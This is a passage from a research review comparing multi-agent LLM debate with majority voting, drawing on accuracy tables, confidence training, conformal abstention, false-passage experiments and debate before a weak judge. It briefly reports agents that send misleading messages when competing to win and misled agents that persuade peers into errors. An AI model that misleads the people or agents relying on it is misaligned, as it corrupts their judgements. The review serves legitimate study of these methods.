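Zhu and colleagues try to create the conditions for a gain in two ways. First, a model gives ten answers, and the debate starts from five of them, which a program picks to include as many different answers as possible. Second, each agent tells the others how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 10, after training that rewards it for being right and for stating confidence that matches its accuracy.

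Five copies debated for five rounds, counting the independent answers as the first. The vote is over five independent answers.

| Model | Test | One answer | Plain debate | Vote | Varied start | Varied start and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 90.8% | 84.7% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 78.4% | 72.7% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HellaSwag | 75.2% | 69.8% | 76.2% | 77.9% | 78.1% |
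| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 73.5% | 72.7% | 76.4% | 74.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 29.8% | 33.9% | 33.5% | 33.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80.5% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 79.7% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 70.3% | 68.8% | 71.8% | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HellaSwag | 67.6% | 66.7% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 68.8% |
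| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 70.1% | 68.0% | 71.1% | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPQA | 26.6% | 31.6% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 80.2% | 83.2% | 87.7% | 85.4% |

With both changes, debate beat the vote on every test, by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama, with margins from 0.2 to 6.2 points. Plain debate ended below the vote in nine of the twelve cases and below a single answer in seven of them, so the same table is also some of the better evidence that debate can lower accuracy.

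Varied starts alone beat the vote by about one point or less on average and lost to it on MMLU with both models. Zhu and colleagues prove that varied starts improve the chance of success, but the proof assumes that more distinct answers never make success less likely. That assumption can fail in the neutral model. If seven of ten answers are right and the three wrong ones all differ from one another, the program keeps two right answers and three wrong ones, so the right answer's share falls from 70% to 40%. Agents that only count answers would on average never make up that loss. A varied start therefore helps only if the agents can pick out the right answer afterwards.

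The measured effect of variety is also hard to interpret. Oracle accuracy in Qwen's starting groups rose from 79.2% to 91.0%, while the average number of distinct answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. For both figures to hold, nearly three quarters of the added answers would have to be right, which seems too high a share. Within plain debates, the variety of first answers barely correlated with the gain (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

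The theorem about confidence requires confidence to track correctness from one answer to the next, a condition that is easier to check. Being modest on average isn't enough. If two right agents each state a confidence of 9 and three wrong agents each state 4, the right answer has 40% of the answers but 60% of the confidence, so agents that weight answers by confidence will move towards it. If the right agents state 4 and the wrong ones 9, the right answer has only 23% of the confidence, and the same weighting moves the group towards the error.

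Untrained models barely meet this condition. On hard questions, a right answer from Qwen carried more confidence than a wrong one about 58% of the time (chance is 50%), and for Llama the figure was 64%. Training raised both to about 75%. Asking models for their confidence without such training may therefore do little. In *The Cost of Consensus*, every agent saw its peers' answers sorted from most to least confident, and debate still did worse than revision alone.

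The training also complicates the comparison with the vote. The debating agents had learned from questions with known answers before the debate began, and the voters had no such training. Zhu and colleagues ran a control in which agents with varied starts learned to pick the best answer but got no reward for accurate confidence. Adding confidence raised accuracy by a further 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Gains on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not part of the training, suggest that the skill carries over to new questions.

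As a side effect of training, agents began to ignore their peers and print only a final answer, which raises doubts about how much the exchange itself contributes. Zhu and colleagues countered this behavior by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", but the reward may have taught agents to sound as if they were debating more than to consider each other's arguments.

### A theorem under which debate beats the first vote

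Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more likely to be right than the first vote, starting from the same latent-concept formula that Estornell and Liu use to explain its failures. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- Every agent is more likely to answer correctly under the true concept than under any other.
- To every agent, the question looks more probable under the true concept than under any other.
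- No agent rules out any concept entirely.
- Once the concept is fixed, the agents' answers are independent of one another, and a new answer depends only on the concept and the agent.
- At least one first answer fits the true concept better than it fits any rival. Hu and colleagues call this the seed.

The neutral model omits the first two assumptions and the last. Hu and colleagues' second assumption gives the truth an advantage by making the question itself count in its favour. It also rules out shared misconceptions as Estornell and Liu define them. The two papers reach opposite conclusions from the same formula largely because they make opposite assumptions about what the models believe.

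The seed also doesn't guarantee that reading other agents' answers will raise an agent's belief in the truth. In the earlier example, five wrong answers lowered an agent's belief in the true concept from 80% to 11%. If one of the five had been right, and had doubled the odds instead of halving them, the belief would still have fallen to 33%. Hu and colleagues' first theorem shows that agents do better with a seed than without one, but not that they do better than before they read anything. To beat the vote, debate seems to also need the answers, taken together, to favour the truth.

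Independence is the assumption least likely to hold in an actual debate. Hu and colleagues concede that it may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases, and both are common when the debaters are instances of the same model.

### What separates the gains from the losses

Differences in model ability are probably the main reason the results vary. Qwen3-4B gained from debate where Qwen2.5-3B did not, and the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' plain debates, so a model's training seems to matter more than its size. But even capable models do not always gain from debate. Yoa and colleagues compared debate among three agents with a vote of seven answers. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% in debate and 84.7% by vote. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.8% in debate, below both the vote (86.4%) and a single answer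 (80.0%).

Whether debate helps also depends on how close the models are in ability. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of different models look for errors in text written by GPT-4. Debate aimed at consensus beat both models when they were about equally good. When one was stronger, debate did no better than that model and performed close to the pair's average, because the stronger model often gave up a correct judgement.

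Harder tasks leave more correct minority answers for debate to recover. Zhu and colleagues found larger gains on harder material across 62 sets of questions. For Qwen3-4B, Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the oracle gap at round 0 and the final gain. Part of that correlation is automatic, because both quantities subtract the accuracy of the first vote, so an unlucky first vote raises both. Difficulty alone doesn't ensure a gain. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPQA, a hard test, was the only one on which debate was less accurate than a single answer for all five text models.

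The prompt seems to have little effect on average accuracy. In most experiments, Zhao and colleagues told each agent to verify its answer against its peers' answers and name the most important disagreement. When they went back to a plain request to compare solutions and revise if needed, average accuracy after five rounds changed from 78.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy on individual tests rose or fell by up to 2.5 points.

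Tight limits on answer length could explain some of the worst collapses in accuracy, but not the whole pattern. Zhao and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per answer on maths and 4,096 on the other tests, whereas the limits in *The Cost of Consensus* were 350 and 1,024. But OLMo lost accuracy on MATH500 even with the 8,192-token limit. Varying only the limit, with the same model and questions, would show how much it contributes.

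Finally, whether debate shows a small gain can depend on which vote it is compared with. On MATH500, after three revisions, Qwen3-4B's debate answered one more question correctly than its own first vote but two fewer than the vote of 20. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to compare debate and voting at equal budgets. If every agent has a fixed number of tokens, reading its peers' answers leaves fewer for its own reasoning. The paper proves that a vote among the same number of agents is then at least as accurate as debate, unless reading peers raises the highest accuracy an agent can reach.

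Zhao and colleagues showed that tie-breaking accounts for little of their gains. Their full procedure uses an extra model call to break ties, and applying it to the first answers raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points. After three rounds of debate, accuracy was another 2.1 points higher. They did not run a reflection control, so reading peers' answers may not account for all of those 2.1 points.

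## Voting, and debate tied to the group's own first answers

The round-0 vote, used so far as a baseline for debate, is also the simplest internal anchor. A program counts the first answers before any agent has read another's, so no later argument can change the tally. Voting also takes less compute than debate. Five agents write only five answers for a vote, but they write thirty if each revises five times, and they also have to read one another's answers.

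### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting also preserves the agents' mistakes. Choi and colleagues' voting theorem applies only if the right answer is the one a model gives most often. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more common, the chance of a right result falls towards zero as the number of votes grows.

Suppose a test has ten questions with two options each. On four of them, each answer is right with probability 0.7, and on the six harder ones with probability 0.4:

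| Questions | One answer | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four easier | 70.0% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| Six harder | 40.0% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| Average | 52.0% | 52.5% | 48.5% |

The vote of five lowers accuracy on most of the questions, but the average rises slightly because the easier questions gain more than the others lose. With 25 votes, accuracy on the harder questions falls so much that the average drops below that of a single answer.

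Something similar happens with real models. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), two small models answered 198 hard science problems. Voting raised the Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and the Llama model's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The largest drop on a single problem was 47 percentage points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Many of the other drops were probably small, since accuracy on a problem that a model solves 5% of the time can fall by at most five points.

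*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones. When all of GPT-4.1's independent samples gave the same answer to a GPQA question, that answer was right only 59% of the time.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, which makes a vote among them less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. Their vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

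In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a weighted vote among 17 models that answer questions about images was slightly more accurate than the best single model (86.7% versus 86.3%). But on 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the majority outvoted it. Five of the 17 models came from one family, and their shared errors contributed to these wrong majorities.

Stronger models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves that adding agents eventually stops making a vote more reliable if the agents remain correlated. By the earlier formula for effective voters, a group of any size with a correlation of 0.2 is worth at most five independent agents.

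### Steering a debate by its majority

Choi and colleagues tested whether a vote could guide a debate instead of replacing it. They tried two rules on groups of five Qwen2.5-7B agents. Under the "Conformist" rule, an agent whose answer matched the majority in the previous round keeps that answer, and the others revise as usual. Under the "Follower" rule, each agent adopts the previous majority's answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise writes a new one. These are the results after five rounds in which every agent saw all the others:

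| Task | Vote without debate | Plain debate | Conformist | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 67.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 83.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Average of the other five tasks | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Average of all seven | 76.9% | 70.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% |

Another table in the same paper gives plain debate an average of 70.5%, because its score for formal logic is different. With either average, the two rules recovered roughly 70% to 80% of the accuracy that plain debate had lost relative to the vote. Neither rule beat the vote, which needs only the first five answers and no debate.

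The remaining deficit comes from the two maths tasks. On the other five, the guided debates got about ten more of the 1,298 questions right than the vote, which is too few to show that the exchange improved accuracy.

On the 100 arithmetic questions, the vote was right on 99 and the guided debate under the Conformist rule on 89. The gap is puzzling because, under that rule, agents keep an answer that three of the five share, so a group can depart from its first vote only when no answer has three supporters. Either at least ten right answers had won with only two votes, or the debates didn't start from the same first answers as the vote, in which case the comparison isn't quite fair to the guided debates.

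The Follower rule ties debate less closely to the group's first answers because it uses the latest majority, which can change if enough agents change their answers. Both rules also protect a wrong majority as strongly as a right one.

### Seven ways to decide

Most debates end in a vote. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that researchers adopted this design by convention rather than after systematic comparison. An exception is *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven decision rules on three knowledge tests and three reasoning tests.

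Under the three consensus rules, the agents take turns improving a shared solution and say whether they agree with it. The debate ends when more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agree. Under the four voting rules, the agents discuss for three turns and then choose among their final solutions. Depending on the rule, they cast one vote each, rank the solutions, divide a fixed number of points among them, or approve as many as they like. Because the agents vote after the discussion, persuasion can still influence their votes.

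Each group had three agents, all Llama 3 8B or all Llama 3 70B. The single-answer scores come from one model reasoning step by step. The voting averages exclude approval voting, which often failed to produce a winner because the agents approved nearly everything.

| Test | 8B: one answer | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: one answer | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1% | 51.7% | 54.0% | 75.5% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
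| MMLU-Pro | 32.2% | 31.1% | 36.0% | 60.8% | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 29.7% | 31.0% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8% | 56.7% | 43.6% | 68.0% | 69.9% | 56.4% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.4% | 78.2% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5% | 54.8% | 28.4% | 66.8% | 59.6% | 60.9% |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. With the 8B model, consensus led by an average of 2.8 points on knowledge tasks, and voting led by an average of 13.2 on reasoning tasks. Voting's lead depends heavily on MuSR, where, according to an appendix, the 8B model failed to follow the prompt when it answered alone or sought consensus. The 70B model didn't have this problem, and voting no longer led on MuSR. Voting's average lead on the reasoning tests fell to 4.4 points, nearly all of it from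 SQuAD, and the lead of consensus on the knowledge tests fell to 0.7.

Groups that voted also talked for longer, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 for groups that sought consensus. Discussion length may therefore explain some of the differences between the rules.

For the 70B model, the choice of rule mattered less than whether to debate. On MMLU-Pro and MuSR, all seven rules were less accurate than a single answer, but on StrategyQA, voting beat a single answer by 2.3 points.

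Kaesberg and colleagues tested the effect of discussion length directly by having three agents discuss StrategyQA questions for one to ten rounds before a simple vote. Accuracy declined slightly with more rounds, although it jumped at the tenth. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly.

Independent first answers helped more. In the standard version of these debates, the first speaker proposes a solution and the others tend to refine it. When every agent had to draft its own solution first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. Under the voting rules, it rose by 7.4 points when agents also stopped talking in turn and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round. That arrangement closely resembles the protocol of Du and colleagues, so part of the gain comes from correcting a weakness that their protocol doesn't have.

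### When unanimity should stop a debate

A debate can also end as soon as all the agents agree, which saves computation but relies on the assumption that the agreed answer is correct. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents agree on a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions in eight subjects and revised their answers three times. Their first answers differed on 1,963 questions, and in 469 of those debates (23.9%) all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The rate ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law. Including the groups that had agreed on a wrong answer from the start, 586 debates (14.1% of the total) ended with a unanimous wrong answer.

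Based on these counts, a group's first answers may still help predict whether its unanimous final answer is wrong. If the groups that agreed at round 0 stayed in agreement, their unanimous answers were wrong about 5% of the time. Unanimous answers from groups that began split were wrong about 26% of the time, a difference that a system checking only for final agreement would miss.

Debate still raised the vote's average accuracy over the eight subjects, from 79.4% at round 0 to 83.7% after three revisions. This is clear evidence against a general claim that debate ends below the initial vote. Much of the gain may come from a second attempt, since DeepSeek-R1 improved from 75.7% to 82.7% by reviewing its own answers alone. Wang and colleagues did not test a vote among three models that each revised alone, so it is unclear how much debate adds beyond reflection.

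Their remedy is a statistical rule for withholding an answer. Each agent states a probability for every option, and a program averages these into a group probability $P(y)$ for each option $y$. The rule then works in three steps:

1. On a separate set of questions with known answers, the program calculates a score for each question, $1-P(\text{right answer})$. The score is high when the group gave the right answer little probability.
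2. It sorts the scores and picks a cutoff $\hat q$ near the 95th percentile. For law, this was the 524th smallest of 550 scores.
3. For a new question, it draws up a shortlist of every option that the group considers likely enough:

$$C=\{y : P(y)\ge 1-\hat q\}.$$

If the shortlist contains exactly one option, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it passes the question to a person. The method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the shortlist includes the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. The guarantee holds only if the new questions come from the same source as the old ones and the experimenter fixes the number of rounds in advance.

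The cutoffs show how little probability debate can leave on the right answer. In law, the final cutoff was 0.997, so the shortlist kept every option with an average probability of at least 0.3%, and it typically had about seven of the ten options. In mathematics, an option needed at least 26% to stay on the list.

Applied to the final round, the rule withheld 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers, but also 31.9% of the right ones. To catch about 480 errors, people would have to review nearly 1,100 correct answers as well. In law, it withheld 97.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 95.9% of right ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. In mathematics, it withheld only 11.4% of the wrong ones. A much simpler rule, which withholds an answer unless its average probability is at least 95%, did about as well overall, withholding 79.4% of wrong answers and 26.8% of right ones.

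Neither rule changes an answer. The questions with known answers show how reliable the group's stated probabilities are, but give no information about the question at hand. The rule also depends on agents remaining somewhat unsure when they are wrong, and debate reduces that uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues asked for a 99% guarantee, the shortlists grew from round to round, often to nearly all ten options, because in the worst cases the agents had become confident in a wrong answer.

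### Going back to a more confident answer

Another possibility is to let the debate run and then undo some of its changes. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, do this for questions about images. They assume that an agent that gives in to its peers becomes less certain, and that its choice of words reveals this. After each round, a program calculates the agent's uncertainty $U_r$, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens in its response, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token. After the last round, $R$, the program restores the agent's most confident earlier answer if

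$$U_R-\min_{r<R}U_r>0.5\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the agent's uncertainty over the rounds. Suppose an agent's uncertainty goes from 0.20 to 0.35 to 0.40. The standard deviation is about 0.085, so the threshold is about 0.04. The rise of 0.20 exceeds it, and the agent's first answer returns. A language model then acts as judge and chooses the group's answer from the restored and unrestored ones.

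On six sets of image questions, restoring answers added 0.3 points for Gemma-3-4B, 1.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.9 for InternVL3-8B. The complete system gained 1.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary debate, but part of that gain comes from choosing a suitable image resolution for each agent. With InternVL3-8B, ordinary debate scored 48.9%, below the 49.7% for a single answer, while the complete system scored 51.4%.

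The results for different threshold multipliers are hard to reconcile with the formula. Nguyen and colleagues report that Qwen's accuracy is 42.2% with a multiplier of 0.1, 50.2% with 0.5 and 45.3% with 1. With only three rounds, any of these multipliers restores the earlier answer whenever the last round is the least certain. The choice of multiplier matters only when the other earlier round was the least certain, and then only within a narrow range. Such cases should be too rare to move accuracy by eight points. Until someone explains this, the small gains from restoring answers are weak evidence. Confident wording also need not mean a correct answer, since an agent can state a misconception fluently in round 1 and hesitate later because a peer has given it a good reason to.

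In *iMAD* (2025), a single agent answers first, and a debate starts only if features of its response suggest that debate is likely to help. This saves tokens when the agent is already right and avoids some debates that would have overturned a right answer.

### The broad comparisons, and later results

Two broad comparisons helped establish that debate often fails to beat simpler methods. In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on seven question sets, three of them medical. Debate did not reliably beat self-consistency or Medprompt, which shows the model worked examples, shuffles the answer options and takes a vote. Results also varied widely with settings such as the prompt and the number of rounds.

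In Multi-Persona, a design with assigned disagreement and a judge, debates ended less accurate than the first agent's opening answer. Smit and colleagues then told the agents how often to agree with each other, which made an especially large difference. At 90% agreement, accuracy on a set of medical exam questions rose by about 15%, and Multi-Persona went from the worst method to the best on the larger test that contained them. An opponent that agrees 90% of the time mostly leaves the first answer unchanged, so the setting may have helped partly by tying the debate to that answer. More disagreement worked better on trick arithmetic questions, where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The benefit of the 90% setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B.

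Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, compared five debate methods on nine tests with four models. They compared each method with one answer from a model told to think step by step, and no method was significantly better in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test. Self-consistency usually did best where it applied. With GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, for example, it scored 82.1%, against 80.7% for one step-by-step answer and 74.7% for Du and colleagues' debate protocol.

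These figures support the claim that debate ends less accurate than a single answer, but the comparison depends on how the model is prompted for that answer. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% on MMLU, well below debate. Zhang and colleagues ran each debate method with its original prompts, so some of the deficit may come from those prompts rather than the debate itself. They also write that, with GPT-4o-mini, the protocol of Du and colleagues scored below a single step-by-step answer on all nine tests, but their table shows it scoring lower on six, tying on one and scoring higher on the two maths tests.

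Debate has done better in later comparisons with a single answer, such as the one across 23 open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. The advantage of voting has held up more consistently, although experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues include clear exceptions.

Zhang and colleagues found that all five debate methods improved when each agent drew its model at random from a varied pool. Chen and colleagues studied the goals agents are given in a debate. Agents that compete to win tend to send misleading messages, and agents that aim for consensus drop disagreements that could have been informative. Chen and colleagues proposed ColMAD, in which agents are told to give each other truthful and informative messages. It detected errors better than earlier debate methods.

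## Debate tied to outside evidence, a checker or a judge

A vote or a stored first answer can protect what a group already has, but it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Choi and colleagues estimated how much a debate would gain from a reference that can. They ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B in which a program compared every answer with the answer key. Once an agent gave the right answer, the program locked it in for the rest of the debate, while agents with wrong answers went on revising. These are the results after five rounds:

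| Task | Plain debate | Debate with locked answers | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K | 83.3% | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| Professional medicine | 80.5% | 89.0% | 79.4% |
| Formal logic | 50.0% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| HellaSwag | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.3% | 89.3% | 83.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 50.7% | 59.7% | 48.7% |
| Average | 70.8% | 82.9% | 76.9% |

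Locking correct answers raised average accuracy by 12 points over plain debate and by six over the vote. No working system could do this, because it would need to know the right answer to decide which answers to lock. The result shows only how much a perfect checker would help these agents.

In the flip rule, locking sets the rate of harmful flips $v$ to zero. Accuracy can then only rise, and with enough rounds it would reach 100% if wrong agents sometimes picked the right answer. Even an agent that guessed at random among four options six times would have an 82% chance of being right at least once, and the program would lock that answer. Qwen's agents changed their answers much less often. On HH-RLHF, a choice between two texts, the locked debate scored 58.3% after three rounds and 59.7% after five, so agents that were still wrong after three rounds almost never switched.

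Choi and colleagues call the result an upper bound, but the bound applies only to a checker that confirms correct answers without revealing them. A source text could raise accuracy further by supplying an answer that no agent would have found. Choi and colleagues also write that the locked debate always beat the vote by a large margin, although it scored five points lower on arithmetic. A locked debate can't turn a correct majority into a wrong one, so the lower score again suggests that the debates and the vote started from different first answers.

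### A true passage for one debater or for all three

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a more realistic kind of anchor by giving some agents a short passage related to the question without telling them whether it was reliable. A language model with access to the right answer had written each true passage to support that answer without stating it. The agents were three copies of a model, which took turns speaking and voted after the third round. Agents without the passage could learn its contents only from what the others wrote.

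The clearest comparison comes from WinoGrande, a commonsense test in which a model fills a blank with one of two options. It covers 382 questions:

| Who had the true passage | Llama-3.3-70B | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one copy alone) | 85.6% | 83.8% | 80.6% |
| Nobody (debate) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 84.3% |
| One copy, answering alone | 88.7% | 87.7% | 92.9% |
| One of three debaters | 87.2% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
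| All three debaters | 88.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |

Giving the passage to all three debaters raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points over a debate without it. But for Llama and GPT-OSS, a single copy with the passage did about half a point better than the group that had it. GLM's group was 3.4 points ahead of its single copy, though the scoring software failed to read many of GLM's single answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from the evidence, not the debate. Becker and colleagues didn't run a vote among copies given the passage, so the effect of the exchange can't be separated from the effect of voting.

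With only one informed debater, groups got between 48% and 81% of the gain they got with three. For GPT-OSS, asking the informed copy alone would have been better (92.9%) than letting it debate two uninformed ones (88.2%).

Debaters passed on even less of the evidence on Complex Web Questions, a set of factual questions that take several steps to answer. One informed debater raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points, and three raised it by 14 to 16. When an uninformed debater disagreed with an informed one that had the right answer, it adopted that answer in the next round only 32% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, based on about 20 cases per model. A single copy gained 18 to 20 points from a true passage, but it was tested on more questions and with a different prompt. The prompt matters because the debate's wording alone lowered the accuracy of a single Llama from 64% to 53%.

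True passages made no clear difference on the questions that Becker and colleagues took from a test of moral judgement. The groups already answered nearly nine out of ten correctly without the passages.

### A false passage

On WinoGrande, false passages lowered accuracy more than true ones raised it. Accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points when one debater had a false passage and by 17 to 23 when all three did. A single copy of the model lost 17 to 29 points when given the same passages.

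For a closer comparison, Becker and colleagues kept only the questions for which two models had confirmed that the false passage pointed to a wrong answer. They then compared each debate with a vote among three independent copies, the same number of which had read the passage. These are averages over the three models and three tasks:

| Copies with the false passage | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
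| None | 75.1% | 74.1% |
| One | 65.6% | 70.6% |
| Two | 50.6% | 38.8% |
| All three | 41.1% | 31.0% |

A single copy that never saw the false passage averaged 73.1%, and in all nine combinations of model and task it was more accurate than a debate with one misled member. These debates were also less accurate than a vote. In the vote, the two other copies usually outvoted the misled one, but in the debate the misled copy could persuade one of them.

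Debate was more accurate than the vote once most of the copies had read the false passage. When all three had read it, debate was ten points more accurate, so the agents apparently corrected some of their errors by debating. The experiment had no reflection control, however, and the agents might have done as well by reconsidering their answers without peers. Llama on WinoGrande was an exception, with debate seven points below the vote. The groups were still far less accurate than one copy that had read nothing.

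An agent that disagreed with the misled copy was no more likely to adopt its answer than the answer of another peer it disagreed with. The misled copy did damage mainly because it disagreed more often. Speaking order also strongly affected its influence. Depending on the model and task, other agents adopted its answer after the first round in 24% to 62% of cases when it had spoken last, but in no more than 17% when it had spoken first.

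These losses are larger than a typical false passage would cause. On the two tasks with two options, the selected passages lowered a single copy's accuracy three to seven times as much as the passages Becker and colleagues set aside.

They also tried two remedies. One added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and should be checked. When a passage had misled all three debaters, the warning raised accuracy after a vote by 4 to 18 points, but it had no clear effect when the passage was true or absent. The other remedy was a fourth agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. It brought no clear gain on any task and lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM. This agent was another copy of the same model with no source to consult, so it could call a claim doubtful but could not show that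 it was false.

### The same evidence with more roles

A group can also divide up the reading of shared evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. For each claim, every procedure received the same packet of the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with passages about other claims, and none could search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

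The most elaborate procedure, the Tribunal, works in four steps:

1. An Advocate and a Challenger each propose findings for or against the claim, and support every finding with a quotation from the packet. Neither sees what the other wrote.
2. A program checks that each quotation really appears in the passage it cites.
3. An Auditor reads the quotations without knowing which side proposed them and decides what each one establishes.
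4. The program admits a finding only if the Auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's. It then derives a verdict, called a certificate, from the admitted findings, or abstains if there are none.

The agents never revise their answers after reading one another's, so this isn't multi-agent debate in the usual sense. It does show what extra roles can add when the evidence stays the same:

| Procedure | Right verdicts out of 300 |
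|---|---|
| One judge (27 billion parameters) | 156 |
| One judge (9 billion parameters, same family) | 186 |
| Vote of five readings by the 9B judge | 196 |
| Tribunal alone (six combinations of models) | 153–164 |
| 9B judge, overruled by the Tribunal's certificates | 195 |

The vote was as accurate as the judge and Tribunal together, and cost about the same. It needed no new role because the judge read the packet five times, with the passages in a different order each time. The larger judge did worse mostly because it declined to decide far more often, and it was no more accurate when it did decide.

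The Tribunal did poorly alone because it abstained on almost half of the claims. When it issued a certificate, the verdict was right 77% to 81% of the time. Certificates improved every judge by 3 to 10 points, but they also overturned four or five of every hundred verdicts that the judge had right. The 9B judge lost roughly eight right verdicts this way, so certificates must have corrected about 17 wrong ones to produce the net gain of nine.

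Pavlíček and colleagues expected that a stronger Auditor, or one from a different model family, might catch errors that the proposers shared. Neither made the certificates more reliable. The result of a hearing depended on which model served as Auditor and hardly at all on which models proposed the findings.

They then removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only the unrelated passages. The judges and the Tribunal should have declined to decide, but they gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since a model can remember a well-known claim from its training. But an answer from memory isn't tied to the packet, even if the procedure requires a quotation.

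Pavlíček and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared one call to a model with five multi-agent designs, using questions that require several pieces of evidence and an equal limit on reasoning tokens. The single call matched or beat the multi-agent designs, which became competitive only when the supplied text was heavily corrupted. That fits the results with false passages, where interaction helped most when most of the evidence was bad.

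### A judge who cannot see the source

Two groups brought back the judge from the 2018 proposal in experiments with language models. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question about a text that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could show the judge quotations, which a tool checked against the text. A debater could therefore choose a misleading passage but not invent one, as with the pixel rule in Irving and colleagues' experiment.

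Models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, so the debate gave a weaker judge useful information. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also reported settings in which a weak judge could tell which of two stronger debaters was right. The advantage of arguing for the right answer matters more than general persuasiveness, because a judge gains nothing from debaters who are equally convincing whether they are right or wrong.

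Both experiments test whether a judge decides better with the help of a debate. They don't show that debate is more accurate than one debater answering alone, and a debater that has read the text has a large advantage over the judge. Some of the benefit comes from the evidence in the quotations, as it did from the true passages in Becker and colleagues' experiment.

Chen and colleagues adapted these competitive designs to a task without a hidden text, and the benefit disappeared. Two different models debated whether a response from GPT-4 contained a mistake. The responses were maths problems written to meet a list of requirements, checks of a claim against supplied evidence, or judgements about whether a question could be answered.

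Chen and colleagues tested six pairs of models and scored them by the F2 score,

$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R},$$

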